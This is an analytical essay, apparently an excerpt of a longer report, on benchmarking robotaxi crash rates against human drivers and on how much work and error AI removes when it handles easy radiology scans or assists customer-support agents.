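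Making driverless cars' crashes comparable with human drivers' took a lot of work because the two are reported differently. Until 2025, companies had to tell federal regulators about almost any contact, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the example of a car scraping its underside as it turns into a parking lot. But human drivers leave about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes unreported. Reconciling these differences is a key recommendation of the RAVE checklist (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation), a 2025 guide to the pitfalls of such studies. Teoh, Kidd and several Waymo researchers are among its authors.

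Teoh and colleagues removed duplicates from 1,692 reports from all companies, leaving 977 incidents. They then dropped those on private property, those with a human driving and those that weren't really crashes. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%, including 64 crashes of driverless Waymos.

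The result depends on that last step. Without it, driverless Waymos would have been counted as having 372 crashes, a rate more than 80% above the human one. Counting only the 25 crashes the researchers were sure about would have put the rate 88% below the human one. They counted every uncertain case against Waymo, so the 68% figure probably understates the reduction.

The human benchmark also weights the four areas by how much people drive in each, whereas Waymo drove 56% of its miles in Phoenix. This mismatch could have badly skewed the estimate, but weighting the human rates by Waymo's miles lowers the benchmark only from 4.06 to 3.84 crashes per million miles, and the estimated reduction in crashes only from 68% to 67%.

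Empty cars matter more, because nobody was inside about half of the Waymos that crashed, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found the same across all companies. Among the more serious driverless crashes, 44% of those with a passenger in the robotaxi involved an injury, compared with 14% of those where it was empty and 66% of comparable human crashes. Empty cars account for about 42% of the difference between robotaxis and human drivers in how often these crashes involved an injury. If the empty Waymos in the IIHS study had carried passengers and their crashes had involved injuries as often as those of the occupied ones, the 81% reduction would shrink to roughly 74%.

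Removing the driver is a real safety benefit because it leaves one fewer person in the car who could be injured. But a robotaxi driving empty to its next customer is making a trip that a private motorist wouldn't have made, so its harmless crashes shouldn't make robotaxi trips look safer than they are.

Waymo's own figures show a larger reduction. *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company found 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries over more than 220 million miles. These results apply only to Waymo, because other robotaxi companies don't publish the mileage researchers would need to calculate their crash rates.

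### Matching the place and the hour

Average human driving includes many daytime trips through quiet suburbs. Waymo's cars drive more in dense districts and late at night, conditions in which people crash more often. Teoh and colleagues could not match the hour of driving, and their San Francisco benchmark includes Oakland and other places that Waymo did not serve. Both problems probably make the benchmark's human crash rate too low.

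Waymo (2025) began adjusting its published benchmark for where its cars drive within each city. Its researchers have since adjusted for the time of day as well. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues combined county records of crashes and mileage with detailed traffic counts from the data company Inrix. Between midnight and 4 a.m. on weekdays, people crashed 2.0 to 4.8 times as often per mile as they did overall. During the same hours at weekends, they crashed 2.7 to 6.2 times as often.

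People who drove in the same places and at the same hours as Waymo's cars would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the overall population. Over 127 million miles, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than those drivers would have had, and 90% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries.

Comparing Waymo with people driving in the same places and at the same hours, instead of with people overall, changes the number of crashes avoided far more than the percentage. Suppose people overall have 100 injury crashes over some distance. Over the same distance at Waymo's places and hours, they would have 141 to 171, and Waymo, with 82% fewer, would have 25 to 31. Waymo would therefore avoid 116 to 140 crashes. An estimate based on the overall average would be 69 to 75, which is about a third to a half too low.

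Whether the matched benchmark is the right one depends on why people crash so often at night. Darkness makes driving harder for everyone, and drunk drivers can hit anyone, so those risks apply to whichever human driver the robotaxi replaces. But a robotaxi removes the risk of someone driving drunk or half asleep only if that person rides in it instead of driving. If a Waymo picks up a passenger at 2 a.m. who would otherwise have called an Uber, it replaces a driver who was probably sober.

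Comparing driverless taxis with human drivers on the road at the same hour therefore raises the estimate, but perhaps by less than Scanlon and colleagues' figures imply. They assume the replaced driver is a random driver from that hour. This is better than assuming a random driver from the whole day, but it is still an average, and the drivers who are replaced may not be typical.

### Matching the occupation

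*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compares robotaxis in San Francisco with people who drive passengers for money, using reports that the companies had to file with California's regulators.

| Who drove | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber drivers, 2020 | 139 million | 2,158 | 15.5 |
| Waymo, driverless, 2022–23 | 1.0 million | 14 | 14.1 |
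| Cruise, driverless tests, 2022–23 | 0.46 million | 27 | 58.6 |
| Cruise, driverless paid service, 2022–23 | 0.27 million | 17 | 63.9 |

Waymo's rate is only 9% below Uber's, a far smaller gap than in any comparison with average drivers. But with only 14 crashes, Waymo's true rate could be anywhere between about 8 and 24. Waymo also had to report every scrape, while Uber drivers may not have told the company about all of theirs. Most of the driverless crashes that Teoh and colleagues read were too minor for a person to report, so a like-for-like comparison would probably have favoured Waymo by much more.

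Injuries are harder to overlook. Somebody alleged an injury in about 24% of the Uber crashes, or 3.7 times per million miles. Waymo reported no injuries in its million miles, which would happen only about one time in forty at Uber's rate. This evidence is weak, but it is consistent with the later studies.

Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors owned, paid for a different benchmark. Researchers at the University of Michigan and Virginia Tech studied ride-hail drivers in leased cars in San Francisco. They combined two overlapping sets of records and estimated one crash every 15,414 miles, or 65 per million miles. Using this figure, Cruise announced that its cars had 65% fewer collisions in their first million miles than human ride-hail drivers.

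Chen and Shladover suspect that the Cruise benchmark is too high. It may count some crashes twice because it combines records, and it uses the higher of two estimates for the city. Separately, the two fleets had 36 and 50 crashes per million miles. By Chen and Shladover's count, Cruise's own cars had about 60, roughly the same as the benchmark Cruise paid for and four times the rate Uber reported. Both comparisons cover the same occupation in the same city, but the verdict on Cruise still depends on how the human drivers' crashes were counted.

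Adjusting for occupation could raise or lower the estimated safety gain. Chen and Shladover point out that ride-hail drivers are younger than the public, more often male and at the wheel for longer hours, all of which raise their risk, though people often assume that professionals drive better because they have more practice. If ride-hail drivers crash more than average per mile, comparing driverless taxis with them instead of with average drivers would raise the estimate.

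Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re compared driverless Waymos with private cars insured in the same postcodes. According to Chen and Shladover, the Waymos had 0.78 property damage claims per million miles, 76% fewer than the private cars' 3.26. Private cars are closer to the right benchmark for passengers who would otherwise drive themselves, though Waymo and Swiss Re had to estimate how far the insured drivers had driven.

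### The New York report

In July 2026, researchers in New York tried to use the professional benchmark in a political argument. A transport research programme at Hunter College, led by former city traffic commissioner Sam Schwartz, worked with the advocacy group Open Plans on the report that Miller criticised. According to Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion*, they reasoned that robotaxis would replace taxi, Uber and Lyft drivers, and so should not be compared with the average driver.

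The reasoning was sound, but the data were flawed. The researchers found that Waymos nationwide had about 67% fewer injury crashes per mile than New York's for-hire vehicles. They also found that Waymo's rate of crashes that killed or seriously injured somebody was 1.5 times as high, and this second figure made the headlines.

Waymo's higher rate came from very few crashes. Nessen (2026), in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*, reports that Waymo had three such crashes and the for-hire fleet had 16. According to City Journal, Waymo drove 220 million miles and the for-hire fleet drove 1.75 billion. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate would have been about the same as the for-hire drivers'. The report acknowledges that its margins of error overlapped.

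Miller describes one of the three. An empty Waymo was waiting at a red light in San Francisco when a Tesla travelling at 98 miles an hour hit the line of cars, killed somebody in another car and pushed that car into the Waymo. A more careful driver in the Waymo's place could not have prevented this. But it would be unfair to drop such crashes from Waymo's record and keep them in the record of for-hire drivers, who must sometimes be hit while stopped too.

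The more damaging criticism, from City Journal, was that the report used two definitions of "serious". For all New York vehicles, it used a broad category that included concussions and fractures, but for taxis and ride-hail cars it used city records of critical injuries, meaning those that threaten life or are likely to cause long-term disability. By these definitions, there were about 13 crashes with a death or serious injury for every fatal crash across all vehicles. The figure for taxis and ride-hail cars was 1.07, which would mean they almost never seriously injured anyone without killing someone.

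If for-hire vehicles had the same ratio as the rest of the city, they would have had about 190 such crashes instead of 16, and Waymo's rate would be about an eighth of theirs. The factor of eight is very rough, because nobody has measured that ratio for taxis and the estimate is scaled up from only 15 fatal crashes. Still, the calculation shows that the mismatch was large enough to reverse the result.

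The same mismatch undermines the report's claim that for-hire drivers are 14 times safer than the average New York driver. City Journal says that on injury crashes, where the definitions agree, the report's data showed Uber and Lyft drivers doing slightly worse than the city's other drivers, and yellow taxi drivers doing worse still. The groups differed little on fatal crashes.

The safety analysis was retracted within days over discrepancies in the city's data, according to Vital City. Nessen (2026), in *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*, reports that the revised version found 62% fewer injury crashes for Waymo than for New York's for-hire vehicles, and 87% fewer crashes with a death or serious injury. Schwartz told Nessen that he still believes professional drivers crash less per mile than other drivers and that robotaxis will eventually be clearly safer than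 both.

Even the revised figures compare driving in different cities. Waymo has tested only eight cars in New York, with a specialist at the wheel and no passengers. The city has low speed limits, heavy traffic and an unusually stable workforce of for-hire drivers. Vital City cites a 2024 survey in which 81% of them worked at least 32 hours a week and 56% had been in the job for at least five years. In most cities where Waymo operates, ride-hail driving is part-time, short-term work, so a benchmark based on New York drivers would not suit Phoenix.

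The revised figures are uncertain, but they suggest that comparing driverless taxis with professional drivers modestly lowers the estimated safety benefit. The reduction in injury crashes is 62% against New York's professionals, compared with 81% against average drivers in the IIHS study. These numbers don't show how much of that difference comes from the drivers and how much from the cities. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* now describes Waymo's early record as encouraging, but still asks the city to make robotaxi companies compare themselves with for-hire drivers before it licenses them. That is a good request, provided the city first records injuries the same way for everybody.

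### How much could a careful driver avoid?

Teoh and colleagues distinguish between how people drive on average and how well a person could drive. The average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. A robotaxi that drives better than that average might still drive worse than a sober, attentive adult, and someone deciding whether to give up driving may care more about that comparison.

No study described here measures that careful driver's crash rate, but the types of crash driverless cars avoid give some idea of it. In the IIHS study, Waymo had 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes than human drivers and ran into the back of another car 91% less often, although these figures are based on four and two Waymo crashes respectively. Jang, who used a language model to sort crash reports from every company, also found that single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes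 than of human ones. Speeding, drink and tiredness cause many crashes of these kinds. Careful drivers rarely have such crashes either, so replacing them would bring much less of this gain.

Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo was not the main contributor in 54 of its 64 crashes, and it was standing still in 28 of them. A careful human in the same position would often have been hit too. As long as dangerous people share the road, any driver, human or machine, will have some crashes.

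Some of the gain from robotaxis also depends on how many there are. When dangerous drivers switch to robotaxis, they stop hitting other cars, including robotaxis. Waymo's crash rate should therefore fall as more dangerous drivers give up driving, even if its software never improves. Replacing more taxi drivers would do little to lower that rate.

### What would the passenger have done otherwise?

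The comparison so far rests on the assumption that every robotaxi mile replaces a mile driven by a human. Companies have given conflicting accounts of what robotaxi trips replace, partly because they are talking to different audiences.

Streetsblog's *Waymo Means Way Mo’ Cars, According To Uber Docs* reports that Uber has told investors driverless cars will expand its market. Uber says its trips grew unusually fast in Austin and Atlanta, where its app offered Waymos, and that ride-hailing as a whole grew in San Francisco after Waymo arrived. But Uber has an incentive to reassure shareholders that Waymo isn't taking its customers, and its trips might have grown in those cities without robotaxis.

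Waymo tells city officials that it wants to replace private cars. If it succeeds, the average driver is a reasonable starting point for the benchmark. But when Streetsblog (2026) asked, the company offered no proof that people were leaving their own cars at home. Outsiders can't easily check, because Waymo stopped publishing its San Francisco trip numbers in 2025, according to the *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* from the county's transport authority (SFCTA).

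YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) is a small independent study based on email receipts. It compared 268 Uber customers in Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area who first used Waymo's own app in the second half of 2025 with 9,493 Uber customers in the same places who never used that app.

| Rides per person in six months | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 | Change |
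|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo adopters, all ride-hailing | 22.8 | 25.3 | +11% |
| Others, all ride-hailing | 12.9 | 11.4 | −12% |

Both groups cut their Uber trips by about the same proportion, 13.8% among adopters and 13.2% among the others. If the adopters' total rides had fallen as fast as the others', they would have taken about 20 rides each instead of 25. The five extra rides replaced something other than an Uber or Lyft, or replaced nothing. The adopters took at most about nine Waymo rides each, so more than half of their Waymo rides appear to have added to ride-hailing.

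This inference is fragile. The adopters chose to try Waymo, some perhaps because they had just sold a car or started a job that required more rides. They also took 72% more Uber trips than the other group to begin with. And the receipts don't show whether an extra ride replaced a drive, a bus journey or an evening at home.

They also can't show how many passengers would have driven drunk, which may be the most important number. If people who crash six times as often as average would have driven one in ten of the trips that robotaxis replace, and people who crash at the average rate would have driven the rest, the benchmark would be 50% higher.

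### Risk per mile and total harm

Taxis also drive without passengers, so a one-mile trip requires more than one mile of driving. *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) analysed 86 million miles that Waymo's cars drove in California between August 2023 and December 2025. The cars had a passenger for about 54% of that distance. The share was 36% in the first month and levelled off at 55% to 57% from mid-2025.

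Human ride-hail drivers also drive many miles without passengers. Abdelhalim cites earlier research that puts the share above 40%, so replacing an Uber with a Waymo adds only a little driving. Replacing a private car adds much more, because private cars seldom travel without someone who wants to make the trip.

The table combines Abdelhalim's figure with the injury crash rates from the IIHS study, 0.28 per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers. For each million miles passengers travel, Waymo's cars drive about 1.87 million miles and have about 0.5 injury crashes. The calculation assumes empty miles are as risky as occupied ones, and that Uber drivers crash at the average rate and drive empty 40% of the time. The careful and dangerous drivers in the table are hypothetical.

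| What the passenger would otherwise have done | Human injury crashes replaced | Waymo injury crashes | Crashes avoided per million passenger miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken an Uber | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Driven, at the average crash rate | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Driven, at half the average rate | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Driven, at six times the average rate | 8.9 | 0.5 | 8.4 |
| Taken a bus that was running anyway, or stayed at home | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

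Multiplying the difference in crash rates by every mile Waymo drives, including empty ones, gives an estimate of 2.3 crashes avoided per million passenger miles. That is about right for trips that replace an Uber, even though the Uber driver is a professional, because the Uber would also have driven some miles empty. For trips that replace an average motorist's own driving, the estimate is more than twice the true figure. If half the trips replaced Ubers and half were new, the gain would be about 0.7 crashes avoided per million passenger miles, less than a third of the estimate.

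Comparing robotaxis with human drivers at the same place and hour has the opposite effect, because it raises the human rate. An increase of 41%, the bottom of Scanlon and colleagues' range, raises the gain from replacing an Uber from 2.0 to 3.0 and the gain from replacing an average motorist from 1.0 to 1.6. The loss from new trips stays at 0.5. Even with the unadjusted human rate, robotaxis would reduce injuries overall unless new trips made up more than about 65% of the total if the rest replace private cars, or about 79% if the rest replace Ubers.

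The New York researchers' traffic estimates, which they did not retract, show that robotaxis could add or prevent injury crashes, depending on which trips they replace. Streetsblog, which shares a parent company with Open Plans, reports that 2,000 robotaxis would add 293,800 vehicle miles a day if they replaced no other taxi trips. At Waymo's crash rate in the IIHS study, that driving would cause about 30 injury crashes a year. If the robotaxis replaced Uber and Lyft trips instead, they would drive 14.8% farther than the human drivers had but prevent a net total of about 110 injury crashes a year, assuming New York's drivers crash at the average rate of the four areas in the study.

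The share of miles driven empty could rise or fall in New York. In California, Waymo's cars spend about 58% of their waiting time parked, but they would find far fewer spaces in Manhattan. The researchers estimate that if the parked share fell to 25%, the cars would drive another 62,000 miles a day. City Journal replies that empty driving depends on how close together the customers are, so a fleet in Manhattan would drive shorter distances between trips. Both effects are plausible, and a trial with eight cars and no passengers could not measure either.

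The number of miles driven also depends on which human taxis are replaced. City Journal, citing the same report, notes that yellow taxis drive 1.43 empty miles for every mile with a passenger, because many still cruise for customers. Ubers and Lyfts in New York drive 0.49, and Waymos in California drive 0.71. At these rates, replacing a yellow taxi with a Waymo would cut the miles driven by nearly a third, while replacing an Uber would increase them.

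## When AI takes the easy cases, how much effort and error does it remove?

A robotaxi company replaces drivers, so the safety gain depends on how well those drivers drove. In medical imaging and customer support, many of the staff stay and AI takes over some of their cases. These are usually the easy ones, because AI is most reliable there and a hospital or firm risks least by handing them over. This saves a smaller share of staff time than the share of cases AI takes. It also changes what doctors call the case mix, the blend of easy and hard cases in their workload, so the remaining cases are harder on average.

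Suppose a hospital's radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans, read 1,000 scans a week.

| Scans | Number | Minutes each | Total minutes | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 400 | 3 | 1,200 | 2 |
| Hard | 600 | 8 | 4,800 | 48 |
| All | 1,000 | 6 | 6,000 | 50 |

If AI takes over the easy scans, it handles 40% of the cases but saves only 1,200 of the 6,000 minutes, or 20%. An analyst who multiplies 400 scans by the average of six minutes gets 2,400, twice the true saving. If AI takes a share $q$ of the cases, those cases take $m_q$ minutes on average and all cases take $\bar m$, then

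$$\text{share of time saved} = q \times \frac{m_q}{\bar m}$$

The effect on errors is even stronger. The easy scans account for only 2 of the 50 errors, so a perfect AI would remove 4% of the total. An AI that gets 1% of the easy scans wrong would make 4 errors where the doctors made 2, so the hospital would make more errors than before, even though the AI's error rate is well below the doctors' overall 5%.

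The radiologists now spend an average of eight minutes on a scan instead of six, and get 8% of their scans wrong instead of 5%, because only the hard scans are left for them. They haven't become slower or more careless. But a manager who still expects ten scans an hour, when radiologists can read only seven and a half hard ones, may well cause some extra errors.

### One reader instead of two

European breast screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram, or breast X-ray, so that one can catch what the other misses. Almost all scans show no sign of cancer, so the second reading is an obvious candidate for automation.

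The largest randomised test is the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI in 2021 and 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that two radiologists read every scan in the control group. In the AI group, AI first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total.

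The AI therefore replaced the second reader for most women, but it also assisted the first. Radiologists could see the risk score, and for scans that scored 8 or more they could turn on marks showing suspicious areas. In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the trial's main result, the rate of interval cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Doctors diagnose these cancers between screenings or within two years of the last one.

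| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The radiologists did 44% fewer readings. Nobody timed the readings, but according to Springer Medicine, the researchers estimated after the first 80,000 women that AI had saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's time, assuming an average of 50 scans an hour.

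That estimate is based on averages, but it is probably not far off here. AI removed the second reading of about 92% of the scans, so the readings it removed were much like readings in general. This was 46% of all initial readings. If the other 8% of scans take twice as long to read, AI saved about 43% of the initial reading time, and if they take four times as long, it saved 37%. The mix of cases matters much more when AI takes a small, unusually easy part of the work.

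The effect on cancer detection is harder to interpret. Radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers at screening, with a margin of error from 9% to 51%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports a smaller gain of about 20% among the first 80,033 women, which just missed statistical significance. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have learned to use the AI better as the trial went on.

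Finding more cancers at screening should leave fewer to appear afterwards. AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but the rates imply only 11 fewer between screenings (82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without). The true change in the interval rate could be anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial was designed to show that the rate was no more than 20% higher with AI, and it did. It did not prove that AI reduces interval cancers, although fewer of those in the AI group were invasive or large.

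Doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of tumours, so much of the difference of 65 was probably cancers not yet found in the control group. Some of these would appear at the next screening, and finding them earlier may make treatment easier. Others might never have caused harm. Reassuringly, each group had three low-grade growths confined to the milk ducts, the kind most likely to be harmless, so AI did not increase their number.

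This also affects the trial's figures for sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches. Gommers and colleagues put it at 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. They could count only cancers found at screening or in the next two years, so catching an extra slow-growing cancer raises sensitivity even if it would otherwise have stayed hidden for more than two years. The improvement is real, but it doesn't measure how many women AI saved from a dangerous late diagnosis.

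### Time from the easy scans, cancers from the hard ones

The Swedish trial doesn't show how much of AI's effect came from removing readings and how much came from helping with the rest. A large German study comes closer. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. The AI, made by Vara, a company that took part in the study, tagged the least suspicious scans as normal. Separately, it raised an alert if a radiologist passed a scan that it had rated highly suspicious.

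The AI tagged 56.7% of the scans as normal. Of the 2,881 cancers, radiologists found only 45 (1.6%) in these scans. The researchers calculated that if no radiologist had read them, screening with AI would still have found 16.7% more cancers than screening without it, compared with 17.6% more when radiologists read everything. They describe leaving these scans unread as a 56.7% cut in reading workload.

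That figure is based on the number of scans, and the tagged ones were quicker to read. Radiologists took an average of 39 seconds on each tagged scan and 67 seconds on each of the others, so the tagged scans account for about 43% of reading time. Their share could have been higher before AI arrived, because the researchers timed only radiologists who were using the AI, and who may have hurried through scans they could see were tagged. The saving in total work would be smaller than the saving in reading time, because suspicious scans also go to a meeting of at least three radiologists, and the number of meetings would fall by only 19%.

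The extra cancers came largely from suspicious scans, not the easy ones. The AI issued an alert on 1.5% of the scans read with its help, and 204 women were diagnosed with cancer after a radiologist heeded one, accounting for 12% of all the cancers in the group. A clinic that bought only the automatic clearing of normal scans would save time but find none of these cancers, so crediting the clearing with the study's 17.6% increase would be a mistake.

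Case mix also distorted the study's raw results. Radiologists could choose, scan by scan, whether to use the AI software. Some used it to read the scans tagged normal quickly, then returned to their usual software for the difficult ones, partly because that software had better tools for them. The AI group therefore contained easier scans with fewer cancers. Detection was about 8% higher with AI in the raw figures, but 17.6% higher after the researchers adjusted for which radiologists read the scans and how the AI had tagged them. A hospital that compared its AI-read scans with the rest without adjusting for these differences would have missed more than half of the benefit.

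### Chest X-rays without a doctor

Using AI to clear normal chest X-rays goes a step further, because no person reads them. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Oxipit's system was the first to receive European approval for this. UK law still forbids it, because a person must sign off every report.

*The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* (Shin, Han and colleagues, 2023) timed 11 radiologists reading X-rays at a South Korean hospital, with the AI's results hidden for two months and shown for another two. While the results were hidden, the radiologists averaged 13.1 seconds on X-rays in which the AI had found nothing and 18.4 seconds on the rest. The first group made up 55.5% of the X-rays and about 47% of the reading time.

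The gap is fairly small, but the study may understate it. The researchers left out every reading longer than 51 seconds, about 12% of the total. Some of those readings probably ran long because the radiologist was interrupted, but others must have involved difficult X-rays.

When the radiologists could see the AI's results, their time on clear X-rays fell to 10.8 seconds, while their time on the others hardly changed. A hospital that already uses AI as an assistant therefore has part of the saving, and letting the AI report alone would save it less than 13.1 seconds per X-ray.

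*The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* notes that AI could take over up to 50% of screening mammograms and 40% of outpatient X-rays, and assumes that this would cut interpretation time by the same percentages. The timings above suggest smaller savings. At the German reading speeds, half of all mammograms would account for about 38% of the time, and at the Korean speeds, 40% of chest X-rays would account for about 34%. Both results fall within the forecast's range, which allows for savings as low as 30%, but its central figures look too high. Forecasters of national output have to make the same kind of assumption about easy tasks.

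The number of X-rays that AI can clear depends on who is having them. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) ran an AI at five English hospital sites for a year without letting it affect any patient. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload* (Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) tested one on old X-rays from two Dutch hospitals. Both studied hospital patients, who are often ill. *Autonomous artificial intelligence for sorting results of preventive radiological examinations* (Vasilev) studied people having routine check-ups in Moscow, most of whom are well.

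| Study | X-rays the AI would clear, as a share of all | Important misses per 1,000 cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Schalekamp and colleagues, Dutch hospitals | 15% | 13 |
| Storey and colleagues, English hospitals | 20% | 2.5 |
| Vasilev, Moscow check-ups | 55% | 0.9 |

The last column is only a rough guide, because each team defined an important miss differently and the Dutch figure comes from just four X-rays. One of the four showed a lung mass that a later CT scan confirmed. Another showed a nodule that earlier scans had found to be stable.

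The English and Moscow studies both report a miss rate of 0.05%, but they divide the misses by all the X-rays, including those the AI would have passed to a doctor. The English study found 31 important misses among 63,083 X-rays. The AI would have cleared only 12,422 of these, so a patient whose X-ray it cleared would have had about a 1 in 400 chance of an important miss. Judging that risk requires knowing how often radiologists miss something in the same easy X-rays. Their average miss rate over all X-rays would be much too high a benchmark.

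Shares of cases can be just as confusing. AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows* describes a Danish study in which AI cleared 28% of the normal chest X-rays but only 7.8% of all the X-rays, because most were abnormal.

Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues reviewed 11 studies, including their own, in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (2026). They reported that AI could sort an average of 42.3% of chest X-rays without a doctor. For the Danish and Dutch studies, however, they used the share of normal X-rays that AI cleared, 28% and 53%, instead of the share of all X-rays. Correcting those two entries lowers the average to about 38%. The highest figure in the review, 99.8%, comes from an AI that missed a third of the abnormal X-rays.

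Few of these studies measured time. The Moscow researchers assumed that the workload would fall in proportion to the number of X-rays cleared, whereas Schalekamp and colleagues warn that their own 15% may be too high because normal X-rays are quick to read. The review credits only one study with directly comparing times, and in that study AI results were ready almost 14 hours sooner than radiologists' reports. Most of that difference was presumably time in a queue, and shortening the queue matters to patients but doesn't reduce doctors' work.

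The remaining work may also change in ways that a time estimate misses. Nash and colleagues worry that radiologists who see only difficult X-rays will tire faster and make more mistakes. Reading normal X-rays regularly also helps radiologists stay confident about calling one normal, and trainees need that practice to learn how. Hospitals could mix some of the X-rays cleared by AI back into radiologists' lists, which would also provide a check on the AI, but each one would reduce the saving.

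### Do the weakest radiologists gain most?

If radiologists read similar cases and AI replaces some of them outright, accuracy must improve most when it replaces the weakest. When AI only assists, the improvement also depends on whether radiologists can tell good advice from bad, and the weakest may be the worst at that.

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and Predictors of the Effects of AI Assistance on Radiologists*, tested 140 radiologists on 15 kinds of chest X-ray diagnosis. The benefit of AI varied a good deal among the radiologists, but those who performed worse without it did not consistently gain more. Years of experience, specialist training and familiarity with AI tools didn't reliably predict who would benefit either. The AI's mistakes mattered more than these traits, because radiologists did worse when its predictions were wrong.

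Studies can make it look as if weak readers gain most from AI even when they don't. Suppose two equally good radiologists usually get 80% of cases right, but one has a bad day and scores 70%. That radiologist will probably score about 80% in the next session, with or without AI. If the next session uses AI, it will seem to have added 10 points. Researchers can avoid this by using one set of cases to rank the radiologists and another to measure the gain.

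*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) describes a related experiment in which the AI's predictions were more accurate than those of nearly two-thirds of the radiologists. Yet showing radiologists the predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Their accuracy rose when the AI was confident and fell when it was unsure. They gave the AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement, and they did not account for both being based on the same image.

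Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case to either the AI or a radiologist, not both. This supports letting AI handle the cases it classifies with high confidence. It also means the average effect of assistance, which was about zero in this study, would have been a very poor estimate of the gain from automating some cases.

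### Where nobody reads the scan

All these comparisons assume that a radiologist would otherwise have read the scan, but many poor or remote places have no radiologist. Since 2021, World Health Organization recommendations have allowed tuberculosis screening programmes to use software in place of human readers for people aged 15 and over.

Suppose a clinic X-rays 1,000 people, of whom 20 have tuberculosis. Software picks out 18 of them and wrongly flags another 150. If a radiologist would also have found 18, the software finds no extra cases, though it may save money. But it finds 18 extra people who need treatment if nobody would have read the X-rays. An estimate that compares the software with the average radiologist would count no extra cases in either situation. The clinic gets the benefit only if it can give all 168 flagged people a laboratory test and treat those who are ill, so the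 shortage may move from radiologists to laboratories.

Late readings fall between these cases. Nash and colleagues cite an estimate that 330,000 X-rays in the UK have waited more than 30 days for a report. In the meantime, the doctor who ordered the X-ray often has to interpret it alone, so the actual alternative to AI may be a non-specialist. A small saving can also reduce the backlog in an overloaded department. If 100 X-rays arrive each day and the radiologists have time for 95, the queue grows by five a day. Removing 10% of the work would let them start to clear it.

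### Helping support agents

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) is the customer-support study in Lobentanzer's review that found an average gain of 15%. The agents answered technical questions by chat for a business software company. An AI assistant read each conversation and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore.

The company introduced the assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who didn't yet have it at the same time. A new product or a busy season would affect both groups. This method is weaker than a randomised trial, because managers may have had reasons for choosing who went first, but it is much better than comparing the company before and after it introduced the assistant.

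With the AI assistant, less skilled and less experienced agents resolved about 30% more problems an hour. The most skilled agents got a little faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The AI had learned from past conversations which replies worked well, so its suggestions gave novices some of what the best agents already knew.

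The study doesn't show that replacing novices would bring the largest gain, because it didn't measure how well the AI would have done without a person. Suppose novices solve 60% of customers' problems by themselves and experts solve 85%.

| Agent | Solves alone | Solves with AI's help | Gain from help | Gain if an AI that solves 65% takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 60% | 75% | +15 points | +5 points |
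| Expert | 85% | 85% | 0 | −20 points |

The novice and the AI do better together than either does alone, because the novice can reject a suggestion that makes no sense. Replacing the novice removes this check but saves the novice's wage, so the company may still prefer it. A better AI that solved 90% of problems would add 30 points by replacing the novice, twice the gain from helping. A company can't tell from the 30% productivity gain which of these situations it is in.

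Assistance and automation are also most useful for different cases. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that the assistant helped most with moderately rare problems, which agents hadn't seen often but the AI had seen often enough to learn. Agents already knew how to handle common problems, such as lost passwords and late refunds, but a company that automates its support would normally begin with those. The assistant's largest gains in the trial therefore came from cases that a chatbot would probably pass to a person.

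### Replacing support agents

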